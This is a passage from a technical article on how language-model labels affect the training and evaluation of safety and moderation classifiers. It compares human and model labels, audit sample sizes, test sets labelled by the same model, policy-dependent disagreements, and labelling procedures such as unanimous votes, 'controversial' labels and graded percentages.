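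The pupils were acting, and the classifier judged each message without the rest of the conversation. Real bullying between children who know each other may be harder to recognize, for people as well as models.

### Guard models

Comparisons of human and model labels on the same texts are much rarer for guard models. The closest is the AIMS label swap, where the gain from human labels was small enough to be due to chance. Most other studies report how a guard model improves after training on model labels, but do not train a version on human labels for comparison.

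The training set in *CHILLGuard* (2026) contains 405,007 samples labeled by the votes of several models. The votes matched the consensus of three trained annotators 86.4% of the time. After training on this data, the strict version of Qwen's four-billion-parameter guard model improved its F1 from 0.434 to 0.639 on one Chinese safety benchmark and from 0.470 to 0.698 on another. The model labels were clearly useful, but some of the improvement must come from seeing so many Chinese examples. Without a human-labeled version of the same data, we can't tell how much better the classifier would have been with human labels.

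A high score can also overstate quality if the same models labeled both the training data and the test set. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a moderation classifier for Singapore's languages, learned from labels by the same three models whose majority vote decided the labels in RabakBench. It reached an F1 of 0.881 on the benchmark's Singlish portion. That score partly measures how well the classifier imitates its labelers, because if the three models misread a piece of slang in the same way, the classifier can learn the mistake and the test will count it as correct.

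In the same experiment, the developers kept the training labels and changed only the encoder that turns text into numbers, and the classifier's F1 on the Singlish texts ranged from 0.446 to 0.881. In the TikTok study, too, the scores of classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's 24,774 labels varied more between encoders than they differed, on average, from the scores of classifiers trained on human labels. Comparing labels on only one encoder can therefore give the wrong impression of which are better.

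Model labels sometimes replace labels from keyword lists rather than human ones. *Protect* relabeled public datasets that relied heavily on keyword tagging, and about 21% of the original labels changed. Most of the changes cleared texts that had been wrongly marked as violations. A current model's labels will often be better than those from a keyword list, even where careful people would do better still.

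### How a classifier can match on average and fail on a topic

A larger number of imperfect labels can make up for their errors. In accounting, *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) compared training on 1,616 human-labeled pairs of texts with training on 4,930 pairs on which three models had agreed. The human labels did slightly better on regulations seen in training and the model labels did better on new ones, although the confidence intervals overlapped throughout. The TikTok results follow the same pattern. GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as the human ones at 3,800 comments and better at 24,774.

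Consistent labels are also easier to learn, whether or not they are right. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), on habits of thought such as jumping to conclusions, reports that model labels were more consistent than the original human ones and led to better classifiers. Three experts then compared the two sets of labels on 101 texts where they differed. The experts' choices were almost evenly divided, and they often disagreed with one another. The better classifier scores are therefore weak evidence that the model labels were more correct.

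These gains are spread over the whole test, while a systematic error affects only one part of it. Only 11 comments in the TikTok test, about 1%, were about border control. Based on the published shares of false positives, the classifiers trained on human labels wrongly flagged about three of these comments, and the classifiers trained on model labels wrongly flagged six or seven. Removing the topic from the test changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004, less than the difference between two training runs.

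Eleven comments are too few for a precise rate, but the direction matches the models' own labels on the 51 border comments. If the rates held on a platform with 10,000 comments about border control, switching from human to model labels would add roughly 3,000 wrong flags, mostly on people criticizing politicians. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends counting false positives and false negatives separately for each category for this reason. However, most test sets have so few examples of each topic that a builder first has to collect enough labeled texts to count.

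## Would the usual quality checks reveal the errors?

Builders usually have people review a sample of the model's labels before training, then score the trained classifier on a held-out test set. Both checks usually produce an average over many texts, which errors on a single topic or one kind of request barely change.

### Reviewing a sample

In 2024, Rao and colleagues had people relabel 500 of the WildGuardMix items that GPT-4 had labeled. The last column shows how well three annotators agreed with one another when they labeled the dataset's test set by the same procedure.

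| Label | GPT-4 matched the human majority | Mismatches in 500 | Kappa among the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt harmful? | 92% | 40 | 0.55 |
| Is the response harmful? | 82% | 90 | 0.50 |
| Is the response a refusal? | 95% | 25 | 0.72 |

The paper takes these figures as confirmation that GPT-4's labels are of high quality, but this is too favorable a conclusion for the response labels. With a kappa of 0.50, two annotators agree on at least 75% of the items. Three annotators then split on at most 37.5% of them, and each is outvoted on a third of those, so an annotator matches the majority at least 87% of the time. GPT-4 matched it 82% of the time. On prompts, about half of which are harmful, the same calculation gives a match rate of about 89% for an annotator, and GPT-4's was 92%. The comparison slightly favors the annotators, since each one's own vote counts towards the majority.

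The audit left out 14,880 of the 86,759 training items (17%) because the researchers considered auditing those sources unnecessary. These included the 1,888 real user prompts labeled by OpenAI's Moderation API, which later missed most of the harmful prompts in the test set. For the items the audit covered, a sample of 500 is enough to estimate the overall rate of 82% to within about three points, but too small to estimate rates by category. WildGuardMix has 13 categories of harm, so a random sample of 500 would contain only about 20 harmful prompts from each.

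The check of GuardSet, the training set in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, was smaller, and its results looked much better. A doctoral student and an undergraduate, both in computer science, reviewed 128 of the more than 208,000 items, judging whether each label was correct and whether the explanation fitted it. One accepted all 128 and the other accepted 127.

If a share e of all labels is wrong, a random sample of 128 contains no wrong labels with probability (1 − e)^128, which is 5% when e is 2.3%. A sample without errors therefore rules out only error rates above 2.3%, with 95% confidence. A rate of 2.3% would mean about 4,800 wrong labels in GuardSet. If the second reviewer was right about the one label they rejected, the limit rises to about 3.7%.

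An error rate of 2% would do little damage if the errors were scattered, but they may be concentrated in borderline items. Suppose that 5% of a dataset is borderline, that 27.5% of the borderline labels are wrong (the share that changed when Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel hard prompts), and that all the other labels are right. The overall error rate is then 0.05 × 0.275, or about 1.4%. Reviewers who recognize every error would have about a 17% chance (0.98625^128) of finding none in a sample of 128 items, and would then approve a dataset in which more than a quarter of the borderline labels are wrong.

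In the other five cases, reviewers would find at least one error, usually one or two, and would probably attribute them to ordinary noise. The sample would contain only about six borderline items, too few to show that the errors come from that group. To measure the 27.5% to within five points, reviewers would need about 300 borderline items, which would require a random sample of about 6,000 items.

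GuardSet also contains many items that are very easy to label. About 82,000 of its 200,000 training items are exam questions, math problems, trivia and general instructions, all labeled harmless. If the 128 items were a random sample, about 53 of them were of this kind, so the result is weaker evidence about the difficult items.

The review format probably raised the score too. The GuardSet reviewers judged existing labels, while the WildGuardMix annotators assigned their own. Either label can seem reasonable for a borderline item, so a reviewer who sees it labeled "harmful" has little reason to object. The datasets differ, so the gap between 99% and 82% does not show how large this effect is. But a reviewer's acceptance of a label is weaker evidence that it is correct than an annotator independently choosing the same one.

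Checking a sample of labels cannot show whether a dataset contains the right examples, even if every label in the sample is correct. The reviewers found almost nothing wrong with GuardSet's labels, which may well have been right. Yet after its first stage of training on GuardSet, the classifier judged 98% of the harmful test items correctly but only 69% of the harmless ones. Adding more data of the same kind made it even more cautious. The likely reason is that about 85% of the harmless training items were exam questions and the like, while about 70% of the harmless test items were prompts to chatbots. Further training with balanced categories, including harmless datasets missing from the first stage, raised accuracy on harmless items to 95% but lowered it on harmful items to 86%.

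### When the same model labels the test set

The simplest way to make a test set is to hold back part of the labeled data. If a model labeled all the data, the test measures how often the classifier agrees with the labeling model rather than how often it is right.

Take 1,000 test texts, each with one correct label. The labeling model is right on 900 of them, and the classifier gives the same verdict as the labeling model on 950. The classifier's score is 95%, but its true accuracy depends on where the 50 differences fall:

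| The 50 differences fall on | Texts the classifier gets right | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Texts the labeling model got right | 900 − 50 = 850 | 85% |
| Random texts | 900 − 45 + 5 = 860 | 86% |
| Texts the labeling model got wrong | 900 + 50 = 950 | 95% |

If the classifier agrees with the labeling model at rate m and the labeling model is right at rate r, the classifier's true accuracy lies between r + m − 1 and 1 − |r − m|. A larger test set does not narrow this range.

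The problem also means that a builder who keeps whichever version of a classifier scores higher may discard the better one. A classifier that got all 1,000 texts right would match the labeling model on only 900 and score 90%, while one that scores 95% may be wrong on 150. The range also depends on r, which a builder does not know if they have never compared the labeling model with people on these texts.

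LionGuard 2's high score on RabakBench has this weakness. Testing on new texts doesn't help if the same model labels them. Having a different model label them helps only partly, because two models can make the same mistake.

### Test sets that people labeled

Having people label the test set avoids using the same model to label both training and test data, but people make mistakes too, which researchers increasingly use models to find. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) tried this on four existing datasets. The labels in these datasets record whether a text, such as a summary, is consistent with its source, not whether it is harmful.

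The procedure had three steps:

1. Four models, including GPT-4, labeled 160 texts from each dataset using four different prompts. The researchers averaged the probabilities that the models gave to each answer, which produced one verdict and one confidence score per text.
2. Where this verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the text independently, without seeing either label, and then discussed the cases on which they disagreed.
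3. Where the verdict matched the original label, the researchers kept the label without checking it.

The models disagreed with the original labels on 18% to 39% of the texts, depending on the dataset. The experts found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong. In one case, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled inconsistent with it.

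Over the 640 texts, these rates come to about 182 disagreements, and the models were right in 84 of them. A disagreement alone was thus slightly more likely to come from a model error than a label error. When the models were more than 95% confident, however, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. A model can therefore help experts choose which labels to recheck, but replacing every disputed label with the model's answer would have introduced more errors than it corrected.

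Nobody examined the other 458 texts in the third step, so any error that the models shared with the original labelers stayed in the reference labels. The published error rates are therefore minimums. The procedure could also raise the models' score but not lower it. Their combined verdict matched the original labels on about 72% of the texts and the corrected ones on about 85%. Many of those corrections were justified, but checking the other 458 texts could only have lowered the score.

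Rao and colleagues rechecked the WildGuardMix test set in a similar way, inspecting only the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human majority. GPT-4 had also helped label the training data. If the same cover story had misled both GPT-4 and the annotators, the recheck would have missed the error, and a classifier that had learned the mistake from GPT-4 would be marked correct. This problem is much less serious than it would be if GPT-4 alone had labeled the test set, because people would have to make the same mistake as GPT-4.

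### Errors and differences of policy

A disputed label may also be right under one policy and wrong under another. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) used language models to audit safety benchmarks, public test sets for safety classifiers. The system retrieves policy passages relevant to a chatbot's response, then one model argues that the response is harmful and another defends it, usually for two rounds. A third model scores how seriously the response breaks the policies and how much practical harm it could do, each from 1 to 3. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 borderline, and anything lower safe.

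On samples from two benchmarks, JailJudge and HarmBench, the version built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b disagreed with the benchmark labels on about 65 of 510 responses. The researchers examined disagreements of this kind and report multiple cases in which the benchmark was wrong. Two from JailJudge illustrate the difficulty:

- A response recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. The benchmark label was "safe". The claim is false and could hurt someone, so almost any policy that covers health misinformation would call this an error.
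- A user asked for a fake news article that would cause panic, and the chatbot replied that it was happy to help. In the part of the response that the paper prints, no article follows. CourtGuard's policy forbids responses that encourage or endorse a crime, so the verdict was "unsafe". A policy that asks whether the response contains anything a person could misuse would make it "safe".

The second label may be correct by its annotators' standard and an error only under another policy. A classifier trained on JailJudge's labels learns JailJudge's standard.

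The researchers ran the same debate on the same responses twice, first with a safety policy written by the industry group MLCommons and then with OpenAI's usage policies added. Although no label had changed, the disagreements on JailJudge and HarmBench fell from about 90 to about 65 with gpt-oss-20b, and from about 90 to about 69 with Llama 3 70B. Each figure comes from one run, and the models' answers are somewhat random, so the exact drop is uncertain, but it was similar for both models. At least some of the apparent errors in the first run were therefore differences of policy.

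The same effect can make a classifier look good on one dataset and bad on another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reached 92% accuracy on 850 responses that three annotators had labeled under the MLCommons policy, the same policy used in its prompt. It reached 66% on 270 items from ToxicChat. Part of the gap must come from the material, since no system in the comparison got above 77% on ToxicChat. But a builder who saw only the 66% might mistake a difference in labeling rules for classifier error.

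CourtGuard's audit of benchmark labels is also biased. To save money, it marks any response that contains an explicit refusal phrase as safe and skips the debate. It therefore misses the error when a benchmark wrongly labels a refusal followed by instructions "safe". The paper's main examples are all harmful responses labeled "safe", so they do not show how often benchmarks label harmless responses "harmful", the mistake that matters most for over-flagging.

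### Ranking classifiers with model labels

Builders often need to know only which of several classifiers is best, and poor labels may be good enough for that. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* tested this on three hate speech datasets, two in English and one in Spanish, with about 9,000 to 20,000 posts each. Three small models (8 to 12 billion parameters) labeled each post with a single word and were given no definition of hate speech. The best, Mistral Nemo, reached a kappa of only about 0.3 with the human majority, while a Llama model and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to zero.

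The researchers then simulated classifiers of decreasing quality by randomly flipping a growing share of the human majority labels. They ranked the classifiers by their scores against the human labels and again by their scores against each model's labels. They compared each model's ranking with the human one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

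| Labels used for scoring | Spanish dataset (DETESTS) | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human annotator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 0.89 | 0.42 | −0.75 |

A tau of 0.95 means that Nemo's labels and the human labels put about 97 of every 100 pairs of classifiers in the same order, even though the labels often differed on individual posts.

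A short calculation shows why this is possible. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on a random share p of the texts and that the model supplying the test labels is right on a share r. If their errors are unrelated, they give the same verdict on a share

r − (2r − 1)p

of the texts. This falls as p rises whenever r is above one half, so a classifier with more errors gets a lower score even if the test labels are mediocre. If r is 0.6, classifiers with error rates of 5% and 15% score 59% and 57%. The order is right, but a gap of ten points has shrunk to two, and a test of a few hundred texts could easily reverse it. If r is below one half, the order flips. The study ranked by F1 instead of accuracy, for which the formula is more complicated, but the result for DeepSeek on the third dataset fits the same idea, because its kappa with people there was slightly negative.

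The scores were less reliable than the rankings. With Llama's labels, the average F1 was off by 0.34 to 0.36, although the ranking was mostly right. Even with Nemo's labels, the average F1 was off by 0.07 on HateXplain, which is more than the differences between training on human labels and training on model labels in the German TikTok study.

The paper's results come from classifiers whose errors were random flips, whereas a classifier trained on a model's labels shares that model's mistakes. One such classifier in the earlier table matches its labeling model on 95% of texts but is right on only 85%. The labeling model itself is right on 90%. A classifier trained on human labels that is right on 92%, with errors unrelated to the labeling model's, would match that model on 0.92 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.10, or about 84%. A test set labeled by the model would therefore rank the worse classifier first,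 by 11 points.

Model labels can therefore support a rough comparison between classifiers trained on other sources, such as guard models a builder might buy, if the gaps are large. The researchers add the condition that someone first confirm the ranking against human labels on the same dataset, and the reversed order for DeepSeek is a good reason to do so. Model labels can't show whether a classifier trained on them is better than one trained on human labels. They also can't give a false positive rate, because when the labeling model wrongly flags a harmless text, a classifier that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

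## Which labeling procedures reduce the errors?

In the German TikTok study, splitting one question into two removed most of GPT-5.2's over-flagging on welfare and personal hostility, and required little more than a longer prompt. Builders can also write a far more detailed policy, have several models label each text, use a middle label for uncertain texts, or have people label some texts.

### Detailed written policies

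Many policies define a category of harm in one or two sentences. Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote much longer definitions in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, including a harassment policy of more than 300 lines with worked examples and rulings on edge cases. Under that policy, a labeler may flag a conversation only if it contains a real target, hostile personal intent, and behavior such as a threat or a sustained campaign. Each conversation gets one verdict on whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm and another on whether harmful material appeared, so a harassing request that was refused can be flagged for intent but not for content.

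The researchers look for gaps in a policy by having models from different companies label the same conversations. When the models disagree, a language model traces the disagreement to a passage in the policy and drafts a change. A person then accepts, edits or rejects the change.

The researchers compared the full policies with one-paragraph definitions on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows how often five models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about harassing intent, per 1,000 conversations:

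| Model | One-paragraph definition | Full policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 57 times, comes from the GPT-5.4 Mini row. These rates describe all traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. The sample had 200 conversations that Cisco's system suspected of harassment and 1,000 that it did not, and the researchers weighted the two groups by their shares of real traffic, where only 0.88% of conversations are suspect. One disagreement on a suspect conversation therefore adds only about 0.04 to the rate per 1,000 conversations. GPT-5.4's rate of 1.0 and its margin of error fit about 23 disagreements among the 200 suspect conversations and none among the other 1,000. So with the full policy, GPT-5.4 and Opus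 4.6 agreed on the conversations that were not suspect but still disagreed on roughly one in nine of those that were.

Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed 191 times under the full policies for harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these disagreements by hand and judged most of them ambiguous, because each model had cited a different rule that did appear in the policy. Other disagreements had a right answer. In one, a user quoted a slur from a song and asked whether it was normal to hear it in music. GPT-5.4 flagged the slur, while Opus 4.6 applied the policy's exemption for people who report on hate speech.

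GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.4 models tested, made a simpler mistake. It flagged the conversation in 93% of its disagreements with Opus 4.6, often because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exceptions listed after it. Labeling with long policies may therefore require a fairly capable model. Similarly, Nakamura and colleagues found that two of their smallest models got worse with longer instructions.

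Four people also labeled 392 conversations from the HarmBench benchmark under the full policies. Berlin and Swanda compared three of them with three models and counted the conversations on which each trio was not unanimous about intent. The published rates correspond to roughly these numbers:

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 17 | 15 |
| Nonviolent crime | 118 | 33 |
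| Hate speech | 9 | 5 |

Berlin and Swanda conclude that people cannot keep such a long document in mind and fall back on intuition. Their clearest example is the question "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" The policy on nonviolent crime lists piracy, but three of the four annotators did not flag the question. Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases. If all 100 are among the 118 conversations on which the annotators split, only about 18 other splits remain, fewer than the 33 among the models. In that case, one reminder that piracy counts as a crime might have made the annotators agree with one another at least as often as the models did.

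The annotators also seem to have chosen only one category for conversations that fit several. Two of them did not mark a request for a note full of racial slurs about a Jewish classmate as harassment, probably because they considered it hate speech. The models could not make this mistake because they judged each category separately. Part of the models' advantage may come from that format rather than from a better understanding of the text.

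High agreement between models also doesn't show that the policy is right. The first version of the harassment policy excluded political criticism of public figures. Labels under that version missed 26 of about 40 conversations that people had called harassment, and 17 of the 26 were requests for invented, defamatory claims about politicians. After several revisions, the labels still missed 48%. Berlin and Swanda did not release the policies, which contain examples of harmful conversations, so outsiders cannot check whether the models or the people were right.

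### Does the model apply the builder's definition?

A labeling model already has a concept of "toxic" before it reads a policy. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested how far a written definition can change that concept, using nine models and five datasets of toxic or hateful text, each with its own definition. Their summary for general readers, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example "you are awful at this", which might count as toxic under a gaming platform's policy but not under a hate speech policy, because it targets no protected group.

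Each model first labeled 1,000 texts per dataset given only the name of the category, and was right on 80.3% of them on average. Adding the dataset's own definition of the category raised this to 82.0%, which reduced the number of errors by less than a tenth. Adding four labeled examples instead of the definition raised it to 81.5%.

According to Casanova and colleagues, additional instructions or examples corrected 34.8% of the models' initial errors but also made some correct labels wrong, so the net change was small. The models gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each label. The prompts corrected 52% of errors made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only 21% of those made with a confidence above 90. Judging by the published counts, these shares are probably averages over eight prompts per error. Only five of the study's prompts used the dataset's own definition or examples, so some of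 the eight probably used another dataset's definition. Using only the dataset's own definition may correct a different share of errors.

The researchers also deliberately gave the models mismatched definitions. The models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points too few texts with a narrow definition of hate speech, and about 9 to 13 points too many with broad definitions of toxicity. Their average confidence stayed between 85 and 91. Because the models followed even the wrong definitions, a mistaken rule in a builder's policy would lead them to make systematic errors with high confidence.

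The datasets' own labels are an imperfect standard for judging the models. A mismatched definition of hate speech, taken from a dataset of Fox News comments, gave slightly better accuracy (82.6%) than the matching definitions, which suggests that the human labels did not always follow the datasets' stated rules. Some of the models' answers that were still counted as errors after prompting may therefore be correct. When the researchers repeated the test on a dataset designed to reduce bias in labels about identity groups, the prompts again corrected fewer than half of any model's errors.

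These results don't contradict Berlin and Swanda's. The Caltech study used older models, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, and definitions much shorter than 300 lines. It also measured agreement with people, while the WildChat comparison measured agreement between models.

Casanova and colleagues suggest asking a model to explain the concept in its own words and using a program to measure how similar the explanation is to the written definition. After controlling for differences between datasets, models with closer explanations tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.41, which accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in accuracy, but the check needs no labeled texts. The wording of the definition also mattered more than the choice of model. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition, while the choice of model changed accuracy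 by about 5 points on average. A builder with a small hand-labeled sample will probably gain more from testing several wordings on it than from testing several models.

### Labels on which several models agree

A second way to improve labels is to accept model labels only when several models agree. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, used this rule to build GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine existing safety datasets. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each labeled every conversation safe or unsafe, and chose from 15 categories of harm for the unsafe ones. The researchers kept the models' label only if all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories, which happened for 20,133 conversations (62%). People labeled the other 12,327, using the category definitions and examples from the original datasets.

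GuardZoo's rule is strict, because a text still goes to people if all three models call it unsafe but choose different categories. The three models also come from different companies. Qwen labeled its training data by a vote among only Qwen models, and DT-Guard used three runs of one model, so the voters in both cases probably shared more of their mistakes. Mo and colleagues describe GuardZoo as human-annotated, although models alone decided most of its labels.

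An invented example shows what a unanimous vote can and can't do. Suppose that three models label 1,000 ordinary messages and 100 threats that people quote in order to report them. Each model is wrong on a random 10% of the ordinary messages, but it wrongly flags 70% of the quoted threats:

| | Ordinary messages | Quoted threats |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 729 | 3 |
| All three models wrong | 1 | 34 |
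| Models disagree | 270 | 63 |

Only one of the 730 unanimous labels on the ordinary messages is wrong, so the vote has removed almost all of the scattered errors. But 34 of the 37 unanimous labels on the quoted threats are wrong.

The effect on a classifier depends on what the builder does with the disputed texts. If people label the 63 disputed threats correctly, 34 of the 100 quoted threats are still mislabeled. The classifier learns a score of about 0.34 for such messages and, with a threshold of 0.5, does not flag them. If the builder drops the disputed texts to save money, only 37 of these boundary cases remain, and the models wrongly agreed that 34 of them were harmful. The classifier then learns a score of about 0.92 and flags every quoted threat.

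The example assumes that the three models make mistakes independently on each quoted threat. If they all react to the same words, they are wrong on the same 70 messages and right on the other 30. Because they always agree, no messages go to people, and the classifier learns a score of 0.70. In BABELSAFE, most human raters rejected the labels on some responses, which suggests that models do share mistakes.

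Builders can choose the models for such a vote by comparing their labels with people's, as RabakBench did with the alt-test. This helps exclude poor labelers, but three models that each pass can still make the same mistake.

What reviewers see alongside a disputed text also matters. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which describes a method for labeling historical documents, cites research in which people who saw a model's label became more confident and tended to defer to it, but did not work faster. Its method shows reviewers two conflicting model outputs, so they have no single suggestion to accept. For safety labels, a simpler option is to hide the models' verdicts.

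### A middle label for doubtful texts

Qwen kept a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the policy. The team had few examples of it, so it used classifiers to find more:

1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two classifiers on half A, a strict one that leans towards "unsafe" and a loose one that leans towards "safe". The only difference is the proportion of safe and unsafe examples in their training data.
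3. Have both classifiers label half B. Where they conflict, the text becomes "controversial".
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The Qwen report contradicts itself about the second step. It first states that doubling the share of safe examples made a classifier more permissive, but then describes the strict classifier as the one with extra safe examples and the loose classifier as the one with extra unsafe examples.

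The first statement must be the right one. Suppose that, in a balanced training set, a share p of the texts of a certain kind is labeled unsafe. If the builder doubles the number of safe examples, the classifier learns the score

p / (p + 2(1 − p))

for that kind of text. This reaches 0.5 only when p is 2/3, so the classifier is looser. If the builder doubles the unsafe examples instead, the score reaches 0.5 when p is 1/3, so the classifier is stricter. The report has probably swapped the two descriptions. The swap doesn't change which texts become controversial, because that depends only on where the two classifiers conflict.

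Under the formula, these proportions make a text "controversial" when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. Qwen chose its proportions by testing on a validation set, so its actual range may be wider or narrower. In the earlier example of label errors, the labeling model marked 40% of the threats disguised as jokes as harmful, so those would be labeled controversial. But it marked 70% of the quoted threats as harmful, so both classifiers would flag them and they would keep the wrong label.

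Splitting the data prevents a classifier from repeating labels it has memorized. It does not protect against a mistake that recurs throughout the data, because the classifiers learn the mistake from one half and apply it to the other. Qwen's second round, in which models trained on one half corrected the labels of the other, used the same split and has the same limit.

The middle label does let an operator choose how strict to be after training. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard treats controversial texts as unsafe, and in loose mode it treats them as safe. On English prompts, the version with eight billion parameters had these F1 scores:

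| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuardMix test set | 88.9 | 85.6 |

Neither mode scores higher on every benchmark, as we would expect if the benchmarks follow different policies. Qwen reports an average of 90.0 over seven benchmarks, using whichever mode scored higher on each. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard model. An operator who knows which policy applies can choose the right mode, but one who doesn't should expect a score closer to 86.

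### Percentages instead of verdicts

A graded label records how many people considered a text harmful. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) used such labels to train a Polish safety classifier. More than 1,500 volunteers labeled 6,885 texts in five categories, such as hate and self-harm, with seven or eight people per text. The classifier trained on the percentage of labelers who chose each category.

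During training, the classifier gives each text a score s between 0 and 1, and its penalty depends on the share y of people who chose the category:

penalty = −[ y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s) ]

The penalty is smallest when the score s equals y, the share of raters who call a text hateful. If 66% of them do, the best score is 0.66. A majority vote would label that text "hateful", the same as a text that every rater found hateful. A cutoff can also give different labels to texts with similar ratings. Under the 60% cutoff that Wróbel and colleagues use for scoring, a text flagged by four of seven people (57%) is safe and one flagged by five of eight (63%) is harmful.

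A percentage from so few people is imprecise, but the errors are random and average out over many similar texts. Percentages also don't force a doubtful text into one category. However, the volunteers chose to take part, and any view they all share will still show up as a clear verdict.

Nobody yet knows how much training on percentages instead of majority votes helped, because Wróbel and colleagues did not train a version on majority votes for comparison. They list this as future work. On 3,000 real user prompts, 78% of the smaller Bielik Guard model's flags were correct, compared with 11% for the smallest Qwen3Guard, and it wrongly flagged 0.63% of the prompts. But Bielik Guard covers five categories and Qwen3Guard nine, and Bielik Guard learned from Polish texts, so the percentages may have had little to do with the difference. People labeled only the prompts that at least one classifier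 had flagged, so the share of harmful prompts that Bielik Guard missed is unknown.

The scoring slightly underrates a classifier that has learned the percentages well. The reference label is harmful only if at least 60% of raters flagged the text, but the classifier's prediction counts as harmful from a score of 0.5. If 57% of raters flagged a text and the classifier predicted 0.57, this counts as a false positive.

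The percentages could come from the votes of several models instead of several people. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree more with each other on texts that divide people, so their votes contain some information about uncertainty. But models also agree with one another more than people do, as they did on the election posts, so their percentages would be too close to 0 and 100. A classifier trained on them would treat many divisive texts as clear. Three models can also produce only four different percentages.

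### Sending uncertain texts to people

If a builder can pay people to label only a small part of the data, it makes sense to choose the examples the model is least sure about. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of this among guard models. Three people first labeled each of 7,000 pairs of prompt and response, and the researchers trained a classifier on these labels. They then ran the classifier on new pairs, about 11,000 responses in all, and had people label 1,000 of those it was least confident about, 400 it had marked unsafe and 600 it had marked safe.

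The classifier marked only 409 responses as unsafe, and people reviewed 400 of them, so they could correct false positives even when the classifier was confident. They reviewed only 600 of the roughly 10,600 responses it marked as safe. If it had confidently marked a harmful response as safe, that response would have been too far down the list for anyone to review.

Having a person review the texts that a classifier scores near 0.5 can miss label errors that recur on one kind of text, because those errors can make the classifier confidently wrong. Choosing texts by the labeling model's own confidence has the same weakness. Casanova and colleagues found that average confidence hardly changed when the definition was wrong.

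*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways to find a model's confident errors on questions about financial documents. Reviewing the 20% of answers picked by signals in the model's output, such as its confidence, caught only 7% to 25% of these errors. Reviewing a random 20% would have caught about 20%. Two probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal states, caught 26% to 40%, but a builder who uses a commercial model through an online service usually has no access to those states. Safety labels may behave differently, but the output signals did poorly because confidence is high exactly where these errors occur, which is also true of safety labels.

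A builder can spend part of the labeling budget on randomly chosen texts and part on texts where systematic errors are likely, such as those with quotations or reclaimed slurs. Only the random texts give an estimate of the overall error rate.

### Costs and remaining errors

The table compares the procedures for 100,000 short texts, using the German TikTok study's prices of about a tenth of a cent for a model label and five cents for a crowd worker's. It adds each procedure's cost to the cost of having one model label every text once. Experts, long conversations and larger models would all cost more.

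| Procedure | Added cost | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed policy | Writing and revising it, and a longer prompt for every text | Fewer, where unclear rules caused them | Fewer, but mistakes in the policy remain |
| Unanimous vote of three models, people decide the rest | $200 for two more models, about $1,900 for one person on each disputed text (38% of texts, as in GuardZoo) | Nearly all removed | Those that all three models share remain |
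| "Controversial" label from strict and loose classifiers | Four training runs | Many become "controversial" | Remain if they affect most texts of one kind |
| Percentages from seven or eight people | About $37,500 | Average out in training | The models' errors disappear, but those the people share remain |
| People label the 1,000 least certain texts | About $150 for three people per text | Some corrected | Confident ones remain |

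Only the detailed policy and the human labels can correct a mistake that all the models make. The detailed policy is probably much cheaper for a large dataset, because one ruling applies to every text it covers. But the policy can correct a mistake only if someone has noticed it, and neither agreement between models nor high confidence will reveal it.

A builder can find out whether the policy or the model is causing errors by having new people label content using the model's instructions. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) proposes having two people who did not help set the reference labels annotate a small sample this way. The method assumes that an ambiguous task causes systematic errors in both people and models, so the pair's errors can be used to estimate how many of the model's errors come from the task. If the two people make the same mistakes as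 the model, the builder should rewrite the policy. If they don't, a different model or more human labels may help. The border-control comments in the TikTok study look like a case for rewriting, because the workers also disagreed on them and a vote of three models would not have resolved the ambiguity in the guidelines.
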